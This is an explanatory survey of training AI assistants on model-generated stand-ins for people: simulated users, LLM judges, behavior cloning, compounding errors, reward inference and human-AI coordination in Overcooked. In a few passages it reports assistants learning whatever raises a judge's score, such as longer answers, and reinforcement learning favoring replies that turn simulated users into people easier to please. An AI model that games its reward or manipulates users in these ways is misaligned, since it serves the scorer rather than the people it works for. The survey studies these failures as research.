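# Training assistants on model outputs that stand in for human behavior

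## What it means to train on a stand-in for a person

People rarely spell out everything they want, so an AI assistant has to work some of it out from what they type, say or do. Developers train it to do this on examples of human behavior. Those examples are slow and expensive to collect, so many developers use a second AI model in place of the person. The second model produces the programs, chat messages or game moves that a person would otherwise supply, and the assistant learns from those.

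In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant that proposes the next few lines while a programmer types. They had Gemma-3-27B-it, an open chat model from Google, write one attempt at each of 4,138 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and kept all the attempts, including those that failed. They then cut each program at a random point, gave the first part to a smaller model, and trained that model to produce the code that came next, as if a person had been typing and had paused there. Their mathematical account of the method describes its data as text "written by the human", but in this experiment Gemma wrote it.

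A person's half-written function is evidence of what they mean to build. The user knows this hidden goal, or intent, but the assistant does not see it. Intent modeling means inferring the hidden goal from what the user says and does. A function half-written by Gemma is also evidence of a goal, but that goal was given in a problem statement, and the code is in Gemma's style. Most research on stand-ins (models, or text from models, used in place of a person's behavior) is about whether an assistant that infers goals well from such evidence also infers them well from a person's behavior.

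A trajectory is the recorded sequence of a user's actions or messages, including the assistant's, if any. For chat, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, write the trajectory up to the user's $t$-th message as $o_t = \{u_1, a_1, \dots, u_t\}$, where the $u$'s are the user's messages and the $a$'s are the assistant's replies. The user's messages reflect an intent $z$, such as getting a text rewritten more concisely. A user simulator is a language model that writes the user's side of a conversation based on $z$. The assistant has to choose its reply $a_t$ based only on $o_t$, and its rule for choosing is called its policy.

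Developers train a policy in two main ways. Behavior cloning uses supervised learning to make a model repeat a demonstrator's recorded actions. The coding assistant was trained this way: given the program so far, it learned to make the recorded continuation more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward the actions that earned more. The usual goal is to maximize a discounted sum of future rewards, $\sum_k \gamma^k r_{t+k}$, where a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes distant rewards count for less.

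Cloning can only reproduce what the demonstrator did, good or bad. Reinforcement learning can find something better, but it needs somebody to react when the assistant tries a move that isn't in the recordings, and somebody to score how well it went. Developers often leave the scoring to a language-model judge, which reads the conversation and gives it a numerical score based on a written rubric.

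### Four jobs and their errors

A stand-in can write text that the assistant learns to continue, serve as its practice partner, score its responses, or act as a test user to show whether the training worked. One model may fill several of these roles. Besides writing the programs, Gemma plays the programmer in one of Ellis and colleagues' tests. It still helps to distinguish the roles because they fail in different ways.

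The assistant copies the stand-in's errors. If a bug recurs in the stand-in's programs, the assistant learns to predict it and will suggest it to the user. The assistant also gets no examples of things that people do but the stand-in never does, such as abandoning a function halfway and starting over. The distribution gap is the difference between how often people and stand-ins show each kind of behavior.

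Cleaning the data can plausibly widen this gap. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (Muse Glimmer team, 2026) describes how training data was made for an assistant that Meta released in October 2026. A model invents a user from sampled demographic attributes and personality scores, gives that user 10 to 14 contacts and weeks of correspondence, proposes things the user might want done, and rewrites them as natural requests. The team then discards trajectories in which the assistant failed to reach the goal. This makes sense for teaching good conduct, but it presumably also removes many conversations in which the request was muddled, and real users send muddled requests.

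Because a simulated user responds to the assistant, the assistant can learn what works on that simulator, which may not work on anyone else. Suh and colleagues treat the user as the assistant's environment, because the user's reaction determines what situation the assistant faces next. A chat model instructed to play a user reacts predictably, whereas people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed. An assistant that has practiced only with the chat model has seen only a narrow range of the conversations it will have with people. Self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself, carries a related risk, since the copies can settle into habits that an outsider does not share.

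An assistant trained against a judge learns whatever raises the judge's score. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) trained chat models on pairwise comparisons, in which crowdworkers or prompted language models picked the better of two answers. Both kinds of rater tended to prefer longer answers. Choosing the best of 16 candidates, according to a reward model fitted to the ratings, raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters. Using human judges therefore doesn't remove this bias. When a bias is specific to one model, using different judges for training and testing helps expose it, which is why Suh and colleagues did so.

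When a simulated user is used only for testing, its flaws mislead developers about the assistant but don't change the assistant itself. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports a rerun of τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model normally plays the user, with 451 real people. The 31 simulators it compared with them were too cooperative and made the assistants' success rates higher than they were with people. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that τ-bench's simulated user cannot decline the goal, so its willingness is built into the test, and every leaderboard based on the benchmark inherits that assumption.

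### Why developers use stand-ins, and for what

The most obvious reason to use a stand-in is to save money. Dubois and colleagues paid about $300 for 1,000 human comparisons and $6 for 1,000 simulated ones. Meta's team says that real-world data is hard to collect at scale. Suh and colleagues add that simulation spares people from dealing with half-trained models, which matters in reinforcement learning because the learner has to try bad actions to find out that they are bad. Confidentiality can be another reason. Dubois and colleagues had real users' instructions from a public demo but could not release them, so they assembled a substitute set from public data.

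These reasons apply to two different uses of a simulator. In *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, Nan Jiang (2025) describes a conversation about tuning a wireless network. Jiang suggested building a simulator first, and a collaborator objected that modeling how the beams reflect would be a huge research project. The collaborator was picturing what Jiang calls a digital twin, a replica accurate enough that a policy trained in it can be used directly in the real system. Jiang wanted a crude sandbox for testing whether the whole procedure, from data collection to final evaluation, worked at all. Jiang would then discard the sandbox policy and train the final one on real data.

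*AlpacaFarm* shows that simulated raters can be useful for comparing training methods without being a good substitute for people in training the final model. It was built as a sandbox, and to imitate a crowd of human raters it used 13 differently prompted versions and flipped a quarter of the verdicts at random. Training methods ranked in nearly the same order whether models or people supplied both the ratings and the final evaluation, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But when people compared the best model trained on simulated ratings with an older OpenAI model, they preferred its answers 43% of the time, compared with 44% before this training and 55% when the same method used human ratings.

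Training on a single, consistent GPT-4 rater did better, at 50%, although that rater imitated a crowd less well. The random flips were meant to reproduce a known failure of human feedback, in which a model optimizes an imperfect reward so heavily that its answers get worse. A simulator that reproduces this failure is useful for studying methods but is a poor source of training data. High agreement between simulated and human rankings of methods is therefore little evidence that the simulator's own data will produce a good assistant.

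Published work can use model outputs both as a placeholder for human data and to train a system that people use. Ellis and colleagues present a method for learning from human text, which would make Gemma's programs a placeholder, but they also gave 18 people an assistant trained on those programs to code with. Muse Glimmer is a clear case of the second use, because simulated users helped to train the released model.

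### Simulated callers before language models

Researchers were training spoken dialogue systems on simulated users in the 1990s. In a telephone service that books flights, a component called the dialogue manager decides what to ask next and when to read an answer back for confirmation. Designers wrote these strategies by hand and tried them on callers, which was slow. Reinforcement learning could search for better strategies, but there were too few recorded conversations to learn from directly. Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006) report in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* that collections of annotated dialogues held around a thousand conversations, while one system of the time distinguished on the order of $10^{87}$ dialogue states. Researchers therefore fitted a human model (any program that predicts or imitates what a person would do next) to the recordings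 and trained the dialogue manager on it.

Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed the first statistical model of a simulated user in 1997. Their bigram model estimates $p(a_u \mid a_s)$, the probability of each user action given only the system's last action. It has no memory and no goal, so the simulated caller can ask to fly from New York and, one question later, ask to fly to New York. Levin and colleagues later restricted the model to sensible question-and-answer pairs. Pietquin added an explicit goal and a rough memory of what the caller had already mentioned. The goal stayed fixed for the whole call, but a real caller may start out knowing only that they want a cheap Christmas flight to Madrid and decide the rest while talking.

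In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues (2005) tested how much the choice among such models matters. They fitted the bigram, Levin and Pietquin models to the same 697 recorded dialogues. The system had to obtain four details of a flight: origin, destination, date and time. Each could be unknown, known or confirmed, which gives $3^4 = 81$ states, and the system could choose from 256 possible turns. They trained a separate policy on each user model for 100,000 cycles. During training, the system lost one point per turn and gained 20 for a completed booking. In the evaluation, they awarded 25 points for each detail obtained and 25 more if it was confirmed, and again subtracted one point per turn.

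The standard check was a matched test, which pairs the assistant with the stand-in it trained with. All three policies beat the four hand-built systems used in the recordings on this test. Even the bigram policy scored 129.9, against 108.2 for the best hand-built system, but its score dropped to 62.9 when the researchers tested it with the Pietquin model.

The bigram policy did poorly with the Pietquin caller because, in many states, it included a detail in its turn as an implicit confirmation, asked nothing, and waited. The bigram caller always replied to this, but the Pietquin caller, like most people, seldom did, so the policy lost points turn after turn. Policies trained on the two better models still performed well with the bigram caller. But all three policies scored about the same with that caller, so the bigram model was also useless as a test user for distinguishing good policies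 from bad ones.

Swapping user models did not reveal a flaw that all three policies shared. They opened the call by asking for all four details at once, and on average they requested more than 90% of the missing details in each state, compared with 24% to 43% for the hand-built systems. The researchers expected that such questioning would cause real callers to be misheard more often and to hang up. None of the three user models simulated a caller who balks at a long question, so training did not discourage the behavior and cross-testing could not reveal the flaw, which the researchers found by reading the policies.

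The researchers had no callers to try the policies on, so they used the recordings to check whether real dialogues that resembled a learned policy had gone better than the rest. The correlation was 0.28 for the Pietquin policy and an insignificant 0.16 for the bigram policy. This agrees with the ranking from the simulations, but it is weak support for any of the policies.

In 2011, Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues tested a simulator-trained policy on real callers in *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction with human subjects*. The policy ran a live telephone line for finding restaurants and pubs in Cambridge, and callers rated 85.7% of 466 calls a success, so practice on a stand-in can carry over to people. The same team also trained a second policy from scratch on paid callers. Conventional algorithms had needed about 100,000 dialogues for such a system,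 which was why a simulator had seemed unavoidable. The team used an algorithm that needed fewer dialogues, and after 680 the new policy matched the simulator-trained one, within statistical error.

But the callers were imperfect judges. Only 63.7% of the simulator-trained policy's calls delivered everything the task required, and callers rated 68% of the calls that fell short as successful. In the team's simulations, wrong ratings harmed learning more than misheard speech did.

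## How a stand-in's errors reach the assistant

Practice on a stand-in carried over to people on the Cambridge telephone line. Whether it does so in other cases depends partly on how large the stand-in's errors are, but also on whether those errors change which reply is best.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A user asks an assistant for a dinner recipe. Half of all users have a dietary restriction, and the assistant finds out only if the user mentions it or the assistant asks. Simulated users with a restriction mention it 95% of the time, while real users with one mention it 40% of the time. A recipe given without asking scores 1 if it is suitable and 0 if it isn't. Asking first always leads to a suitable recipe but takes the user some effort, so it scores 0.9.

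The difficult case is a user who mentions nothing. Among simulated users, the chance that such a user has a restriction is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.05}{0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5} \approx 0.05,$$

and among people it is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.60}{0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.5} = 0.375.$$

Asking is worthwhile when this chance is above 10%, because an immediate answer then scores less than 0.9 on average. The assistant should therefore ask people but not simulated users.

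| Assistant | Score with simulated users | Score with people |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0.975 | 0.70 |
| Asks after silence | 0.9475 | 0.92 |

The assistant that never asks fails only with silent users who have a restriction, who make up 2.5% of simulated users and 30% of real ones. The other assistant scores 0.9 with every silent user and 1 with the rest. A developer who compares the two on simulated users picks the one that never asks because its average score is 0.0275 higher, but its average with real users is 0.22 lower. Reinforcement learning against the same simulated users would also train the assistant not to ask, and it would then score a reassuring 0.975 on a matched test.

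The developer's choice flips when simulated users mention their restrictions about 89% of the time. At 85%, simulated users would still be far more forthcoming than people are, but the developer would choose the right assistant. Raising the rate from 85% to 95% changes that decision, even though it adds a much smaller error than raising it from 40% to 85%.

### How far the score can move

Developers seldom know these rates, so a limit that depends on a single measure of the stand-in's accuracy is useful. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Suppose that at every turn, if a person and a stand-in have the same hidden goal and the same conversation so far, the total variation distance between the distributions of their next messages is at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose also that the assistant is fixed,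 the conversation has $T$ user turns, and the best and worst possible scores are $R$ apart.

If two distributions are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, it is possible to draw one message from each in such a way that the two messages are identical with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Now run the two conversations side by side, drawing the messages like this at every turn. As long as the messages match, the assistant has the same text in front of it in both conversations and, given the same random draws, it gives the same reply. Both conversations therefore stay identical to the end with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. If they do, their scores are equal, and if they don't, their scores differ by at most $R$. So the expected scores $J$ satisfy

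$$|J_{\text{person}} - J_{\text{stand-in}}| \le R\,\bigl(1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\bigr).$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $T = 5$, the right-hand side is about $0.23R$. On a scale from 0 to 100, an assistant that scores 70 with the stand-in could score anywhere from 47 to 93 with people. Over 20 turns the limit grows to $0.64R$, which rules out very little. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, use a result of the same form for a model that imitates an expert. Up to constants, the loss is at most the range of scores times a distance between whole trajectories.

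The recipe example reaches the worst case that the bound describes. People and simulated users behave alike when they have no restriction and differ by 0.55 when they have one, for an average of 0.275. The assistant that never asks loses exactly that much when it moves from simulated users to people. Checking with the user makes an assistant less dependent on the accuracy of its stand-in. The assistant that asks never scores below 0.9, so its $R$ is only 0.1 and it loses a tenth as much.

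$\varepsilon$ is awkward to measure because two people with the same goal rarely type the same sentence, so comparing exact wordings would put $\varepsilon$ near 1. Developers can instead sort messages into categories, such as "mentions a restriction", but the bound then covers only assistants whose replies and scores depend on the category and not on the wording.

A worse problem is that training changes the assistant, which changes the conversations. Developers estimate $\varepsilon$ from recorded conversations between people and an earlier assistant, so the estimate covers none of the new ones. Suppose that at one turn out of five the new assistant does something absent from the recordings, and that people's reactions to it differ from the stand-in's by 0.6. The limit then rises from $0.23R$ to $0.67R$.

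Training also tends to move toward such places because it reinforces whatever works on the stand-in, as happened with the policy trained on the bigram caller. In *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, Jiang lists human psychology among the things developers may be unable to simulate accurately enough for a digital twin.

### Errors that compound

Behavior cloning has a similar problem even without reinforcement learning, because a clone's mistakes change the situations it faces next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a clone departs from the demonstrator's action with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the demonstrator visited. In a task of $T$ steps, it has $T$ chances to make a mistake, and one mistake may lead to a situation the recordings don't cover, where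 it can go wrong at every remaining step. The extra loss can therefore reach the order of $T^2\varepsilon$, whereas it would be only $T\varepsilon$ for $T$ unrelated predictions.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a case by Kääriäinen in which this growth occurs. A model predicts each item in a sequence from the item before it. If it is wrong 1% of the time when the previous item is correct, the paper's formula gives about 9 expected mistakes in 50 steps when the model works from its own predictions. Without compounding, the expected number would be 0.5.

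Their remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which starts by letting an ordinary clone act. The demonstrator marks what they would have done in each situation the clone reached, and the clone trains again on the old and new data together. After enough rounds, the extra cost is roughly $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ now measures error in the situations that the clones reach, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterward. When mistakes are easy to recover from, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length $T$. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method.

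A fine-tuned simulator is a clone of real users, so it can drift in this way during a long chat. To apply DAgger to it, developers would have to keep asking people what they would type next in conversations that the simulator had started. DAgger is much easier to apply to an assistant that clones a stand-in, because developers can query the stand-in as often as they like. But training on its answers only brings the assistant closer to the stand-in.

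Later theory has narrowed the claim about quadratic growth. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analyzed cloning with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models, which penalizes a model for giving low probability to the recorded action. They proved that the number of recordings needed does not have to grow with the length of the task if the total reward stays within a fixed range, the class of policies is not too complex, and the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, clones did no worse on longer tasks.

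The condition that the learner can represent the demonstrator is doubtful for stand-ins. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that errors can again build up with length when this condition fails. The experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) suggest that this mismatch, more than a shortage of data, explains why cloning gets worse on long tasks. The condition may fail for a small model that imitates a large one, or for a simulator that imitates people who were looking at something the chat log doesn't contain.

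Mistakes in the demonstrations are a separate problem. Sriraman and colleagues studied an expert who acts well but does something else with probability $\eta$ at each step. To match the expert's clean behavior, a learner that has only recordings may need a number of them that grows exponentially with their length. With $\eta = 0.2$ and 30 steps, only about one recording in 800 contains no slip. If the learner can query the same error-prone expert in situations the learner itself reaches, the amount of data it needs grows far more slowly. If the aim is to learn good code, programs from a model that often fails at the task are noisy in this sense.

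### Missing, invented and mislinked behavior

What the assistant learns from a stand-in's errors depends on their kind as well as their size. If a stand-in doesn't do something that people do, the assistant gets no practice with it. If it does something that people don't, such as listing every requirement in the opening message, the assistant may come to depend on a cue that real users never supply. A stand-in may also do what people do, as often as they do it, but for different reasons, so that the same message reflects a different goal than it would coming from a person.

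Comparing simulated logs with real ones can reveal human behavior that the stand-in lacks and behavior that only the stand-in shows. Recall is the share of human behavior that the stand-in covers, and precision is the share of the stand-in's behavior that people also show. A stand-in can score well on both and still link a behavior to the wrong goal, as a second hypothetical example shows.

Suppose users paste a broken function into a chat, and half of them only want it fixed while the other half want to understand why it broke. Among people, 60% of those who want a fix write a one-line message, as do 20% of those who want an explanation. The stand-in swaps these two rates, but 40% of its messages overall are one line long, the same as among people.

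An assistant trained on the stand-in learns to explain the bug after a short message and only fix it after a long one. It gives simulated users what they want 70% of the time, the best possible from message length alone. With people it is right 30% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. The bound still holds because it compares users who have the same goal. For either goal, the distance between simulated users and people is 0.4, which equals the drop in the score. A developer who compared only the overall frequencies of short and long messages would have measured a distance of zero.

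A related fault occurs in simulators built to test recommendation systems. Designers give each simulated user preferences, which should determine what the user engages with, and an activity trait, which should determine only how long the user browses. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) reports that the activity trait also affects the preferences and so distorts the satisfaction scores used to evaluate the recommender. Average satisfaction, which these tests usually report, does not reveal the problem.

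### Why behavior does not reveal goals by itself

To check the link between behavior and goal, developers would need to know what real users wanted, but a log records only what they did. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that observing more behavior cannot make up for this missing information. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner $p$, which turns $R$ into behavior and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behavior, $\pi = p(R)$.

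Any reward function can explain any behavior, given a suitable planner (a way of turning a reward function into actions). Someone who always books the cheapest flight may want to save money and be good at it, may want to spend as much as possible and be consistently bad at it, or may want nothing in particular and book cheap flights out of habit. All three explanations predict the same bookings in every situation, so watching the person for longer can't show which is right.

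Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the hopeless spender, however contrived that account seems. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By that measure, the hopeless spender is barely more complicated than the saver, because its program only adds one minus sign to the reward and another to the planner. The creature of habit is simpler than any account that people would find reasonable, because its program has to describe only the behavior. This part of the argument depends on the choice of programming language, and they present it as semi-formal.

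*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares the problem with two physical theories that always make the same predictions. A physicist can safely use either theory, but an assistant has to act on the goal it infers, and the saver and the hopeless spender need opposite kinds of help.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring goals requires "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they fall short. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally.

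When developers use a stand-in, they write the goal into the simulator's instructions, so they know both the goal and the behavior, and the assistant can learn from labeled pairs. But the simulator's prediction of how someone with that goal would behave is itself a planner. It still contains the assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say somebody must supply. Nobody has stated that assumption, and the assistant learns it as if it were a fact about people.

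### How wrong a model of people can be

The usual explicit assumption is noisy rationality: people tend to choose the option that is better for them, but not always. If option $j$ is worth $U_j$ to the user, the probability of choosing it is

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{\beta U_j}}{\sum_k e^{\beta U_k}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. Nobody expects this to be exactly right, so it matters how quickly a wrong model of people spoils the inferred goal.

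Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied a learner that picks the reward parameters $\theta$ under which a person's observed actions are most probable, according to its model of that person. They proved that when actions vary continuously, the model can be arbitrarily close to the person's true behavior in every situation and still lead to an error more than half the largest possible, measured as squared distance between parameters. Their proof alters the person's behavior at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which is not how human biases usually work.

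Their second result assumes that behavior responds to rewards in a regular way: once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes that action attractive again. The technical condition is strong log-concavity in $\theta$, with a constant $c > 0$. The expected squared error of the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$ is then at most proportional to the error of the model of the person:

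$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\bigr].$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the true parameter, $\pi^*$ is the person's behavior, $\tilde\pi$ is the model of that behavior, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two are. The average is over the situations $s$ that the person visits.

To test this with real behavior, the researchers had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a falling craft onto a pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a clone to imitate the pooled play and treated it as the true person. They then inferred the pad's position using models that ranged from a near-perfect player to the clone itself. The inference improved as the model got closer to the clone.

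This is encouraging, but it concerns one unknown number in one game, and the "person" was a clone. Like the bound on scores, the second result averages only over situations that people already visit, and an assistant that acts on its inference can take them to others. Hong and colleagues note that in some new environments, a small error about the goal leads to a large loss.

### Expecting people to be too rational

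Language models tend to overestimate how rational people are, which bears directly on $\beta$. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, had five models predict human choices between pairs of gambles, such as a certain $5 against an even chance of $10. They compared the predictions with what people chose in 9,831 such problems, and with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher expected value.

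People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with that rule. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of those choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule. When the researchers told it to make the choices itself, as a participant would, the correlation was 0.90. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were noisy, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes ignored the probabilities. Reasoning raised GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the rule from 0.41 to 0.93, but its agreement with people's real choices rose only from 0.60 to 0.64. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers came closer to what people had chosen.

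This means that a stand-in's behavior reveals its goal too clearly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one option is worth one unit more to the user than the other. A person with $\beta = 1$ picks the better option 73% of the time, while a stand-in with $\beta = 4$ picks it 98% of the time. If an assistant trained on the stand-in starts with no idea which option the user prefers, it will be 98% sure after seeing the user make one choice and will see little reason to ask, though it will be right only 73% of the time.

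Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse task, in which a model sees somebody's choice and infers what that person likes. GPT-4o ranked 47 choices of candy by how strongly each suggested a liking for one particular item, and its rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with human rankings. Psychologists had already found that people, too, interpret others as more rational than they are. A model can therefore interpret people's choices as other people do and still imitate their behavior poorly. The researchers suggest training separate models for the two purposes.

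The models in that experiment date from 2024. Later studies mostly look at the choices models make for themselves, which is weaker evidence about how they would play a user. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that models' decisions were generally consistent with expected utility, and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning models maximize expected gains when they have no explicit instructions about the task. The overview in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) is more mixed, reporting that models are more consistent than people in choices that resemble gambling, but also more impatient for rewards and easier to nudge. So "too rational" is a good description of how models gamble, but it may not fit their other choices.

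### Simulated users who change with the assistant

A person's age, experience and tastes are settled before the conversation starts. A simulated user has only the traits in its instructions, and the model fills in the rest from the text in its context, including what the assistant says. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, call the resulting problem user drift. They imagine two health-coaching assistants, one technical and one general, each talking to a simulated 30-year-old man. The model may start playing him as a serious athlete in response to the technical coach, and as someone who rarely exercises in response to the general one.

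That can invalidate a comparison between the two coaches. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that athletes rate any coach 6 and everyone else rates any coach 8, so the coaches are equally good. If 80% of the technical coach's simulated users end up as athletes and 30% of the general coach's do, the average ratings will be 6.4 and 7.4. In Lin and colleagues' notation, the observed effect is the true effect plus a selection bias, $\tau^{\text{obs}} = \tau^{\text{ATE}} + \delta_{\text{SB}}$, and here the whole difference is bias. If satisfaction is also the training reward, reinforcement learning could favor replies that turn the simulated user into someone easier to please.

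Researchers usually cannot see the traits a model has filled in, so Lin and colleagues looked for drift with negative controls, which are questions whose answers the assistant should not be able to affect. In one test, simulated users talked to an assistant told to discuss a book either favorably or unfavorably. The researchers then asked about the users' race, citizenship and politics, and whether they had heard of the book before. In a real experiment, the answers would differ between the two groups only by chance.

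Lin and colleagues found substantial differences for most of the six models they tried, in this test, a similar one about films, and a political survey that opened with a leading statement. In the film test, the two models they expected to be weakest at inferring context showed very little drift. They take this as a sign that drift comes from a model's skill at inferring a coherent person from context. If they are right, more capable stand-ins will not fix the drift and may make it worse.

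Their remedy is to ask the simulated user about further traits, fix some of those traits by writing the answers into its instructions, and run the comparison again. This reduced drift for many models, though GPT-OSS-20B barely changed in the conversations about books and films. The choice of traits mattered a lot. In the survey, adding region, income, education and marital status, which developers typically include in a persona, increased drift for several models. Drift fell later, after the researchers added religion and then questions about the topic itself, such as whether the user worked in an industry that often employs immigrants.

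## An Overcooked partner trained with and without human data

One way to prepare an assistant to work with people is to make its stand-in more like a person. Another is to let it practice with many different stand-ins, in the hope that their range of behavior includes how people behave. Researchers have compared the two approaches most directly in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen.

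*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the version of Overcooked that later studies use or adapt. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns both players 20 points. At every step, a player can move in one of four directions, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of them.

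The five kitchens present different challenges. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide. In Coordination Ring, they have to agree on which way to go around. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for some of the jobs. In Forced Coordination, the cooks are in separate rooms, so neither can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter is quicker than carrying them around it.

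The assistant has to infer the person's next step, such as whether someone with empty hands is going for an onion or a dish. It doesn't have to infer the person's goal from a very large set, as it would in an open-ended building game, because both players know that the goal is to make soup.

### Why mistakes cost more in cooperation

By 2019, agents trained mainly against copies of themselves had done very well against human experts at Go, Dota and StarCraft without ever practicing with people. Carroll and colleagues argued that this worked because those games are competitive, and used two small game trees to explain why. In each tree, the AI picks left or right, then a person does, and the two choices determine the score.

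In the competitive tree, the person wants the AI's score to be low. The AI goes right, where the lowest score the person can give it is 3. If the person slips and picks the other option, the AI gets 7. In the cooperative tree, both want a high score. The AI goes left because one of the options there is worth 8 and a perfect partner would take it. If the person slips, both players get 1, the lowest score in the tree.

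So an agent that plans for a perfect opponent always gets at least what it planned for, but an agent that plans for a perfect partner can get less. Suppose going right in the cooperative tree always earns 5 (an invented number). If the person picks the better option with probability $p$, going left is worthwhile only when $8p + (1-p) > 5$, which means $p > 4/7$, or about 57%. To choose well, the assistant needs to know roughly how often people pick the better option.

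The habits agents learned in self-play also got in people's way. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents usually played as if everyone would circulate in one direction during a given part of the job. When a person came the other way, the two kept colliding until the person gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agents used only one of the two pots and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the other.

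### Practice with a cloned player

To give an assistant some experience of human play, Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing together. After discarding the worst games, they had 12 to 17 per kitchen, typically 16. They randomly split these in half and trained a clone on each half by behavior cloning. One clone served as the assistant's practice partner. The other, which they called the proxy, served only as a test partner.

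This test is only slightly stricter than a matched one, because both clones came from the same group of players and the same training method, so they probably share many faults. For example, neither learns during a game, and both tended to get stuck walking into the other player, as clones do when their errors compound. The researchers had to make them take a random action after three steps in one place.

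The assistant trained by reinforcement learning with the clone as its partner. In most kitchens it had to start with self-play and switch gradually to the clone, because otherwise it left the work to the clone and never learned to cook. The researchers compared it with a self-play agent and with an agent from a population of three that trained with one another.

When paired with the proxy, the self-play and population agents did far worse than when paired with themselves, and often no better than a clone paired with the proxy. The assistant trained with a clone did much better. An assistant trained with the proxy itself generally did better still, and the difference between these two assistants is the performance lost to errors in the training clone.

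That loss was much larger for a planning program, which searches ahead instead of learning from practice. The program played well with the clone it had planned around, but when it was paired with the other clone, the two got stuck in loops and delivered little or nothing. Both players always chose their single most likely action, which made the problem worse.

The researchers then recruited 60 people online, and each played all five kitchens with one of the three assistants. The clone-trained assistant scored higher than the other two assistants in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. In some cases, it and its human partner outscored two people playing together. Its advantage was smaller with human partners than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people learn an unusual partner's habits and adapt to them, which the proxy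 can't do.

The clone predicted these participants much less accurately than it predicted the proxy, but practice with it still helped. It only had to predict people better than self-play, which in effect assumes that everyone plays as the agent does. The clone's accuracy still seems to have mattered. The assistant did best in Cramped Room, in Coordination Ring and from one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, where the clone predicted well. It did less well in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the clone predicted very poorly.

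The result also depends somewhat on which games are counted. The researchers excluded 41 games. In many of them, the participant mostly watched the assistant or got in its way to see what it would do. With those games included, the advantage over self-play is not quite statistically significant ($p = 0.06$). Real users also test assistants this way, so the larger sample may be more realistic.

### Variety in place of human data

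Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. A clone plays more erratically than a self-play agent, so the assistant may have benefited just from encountering more kinds of situations, whether or not the clone resembled a person. They thought this unlikely, because population training should also have made agents more robust and hadn't helped. But they allowed that practice in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

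In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) produced a variety of training partners without using human data. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, starts by training 32 self-play agents separately, each from a different random starting point, so that they settle on different habits. The researchers saved three versions of each agent, one before training, one when it earned half its final score, and one at the end of training. They froze these 96 partners and trained the assistant with them, so only the assistant could adapt.

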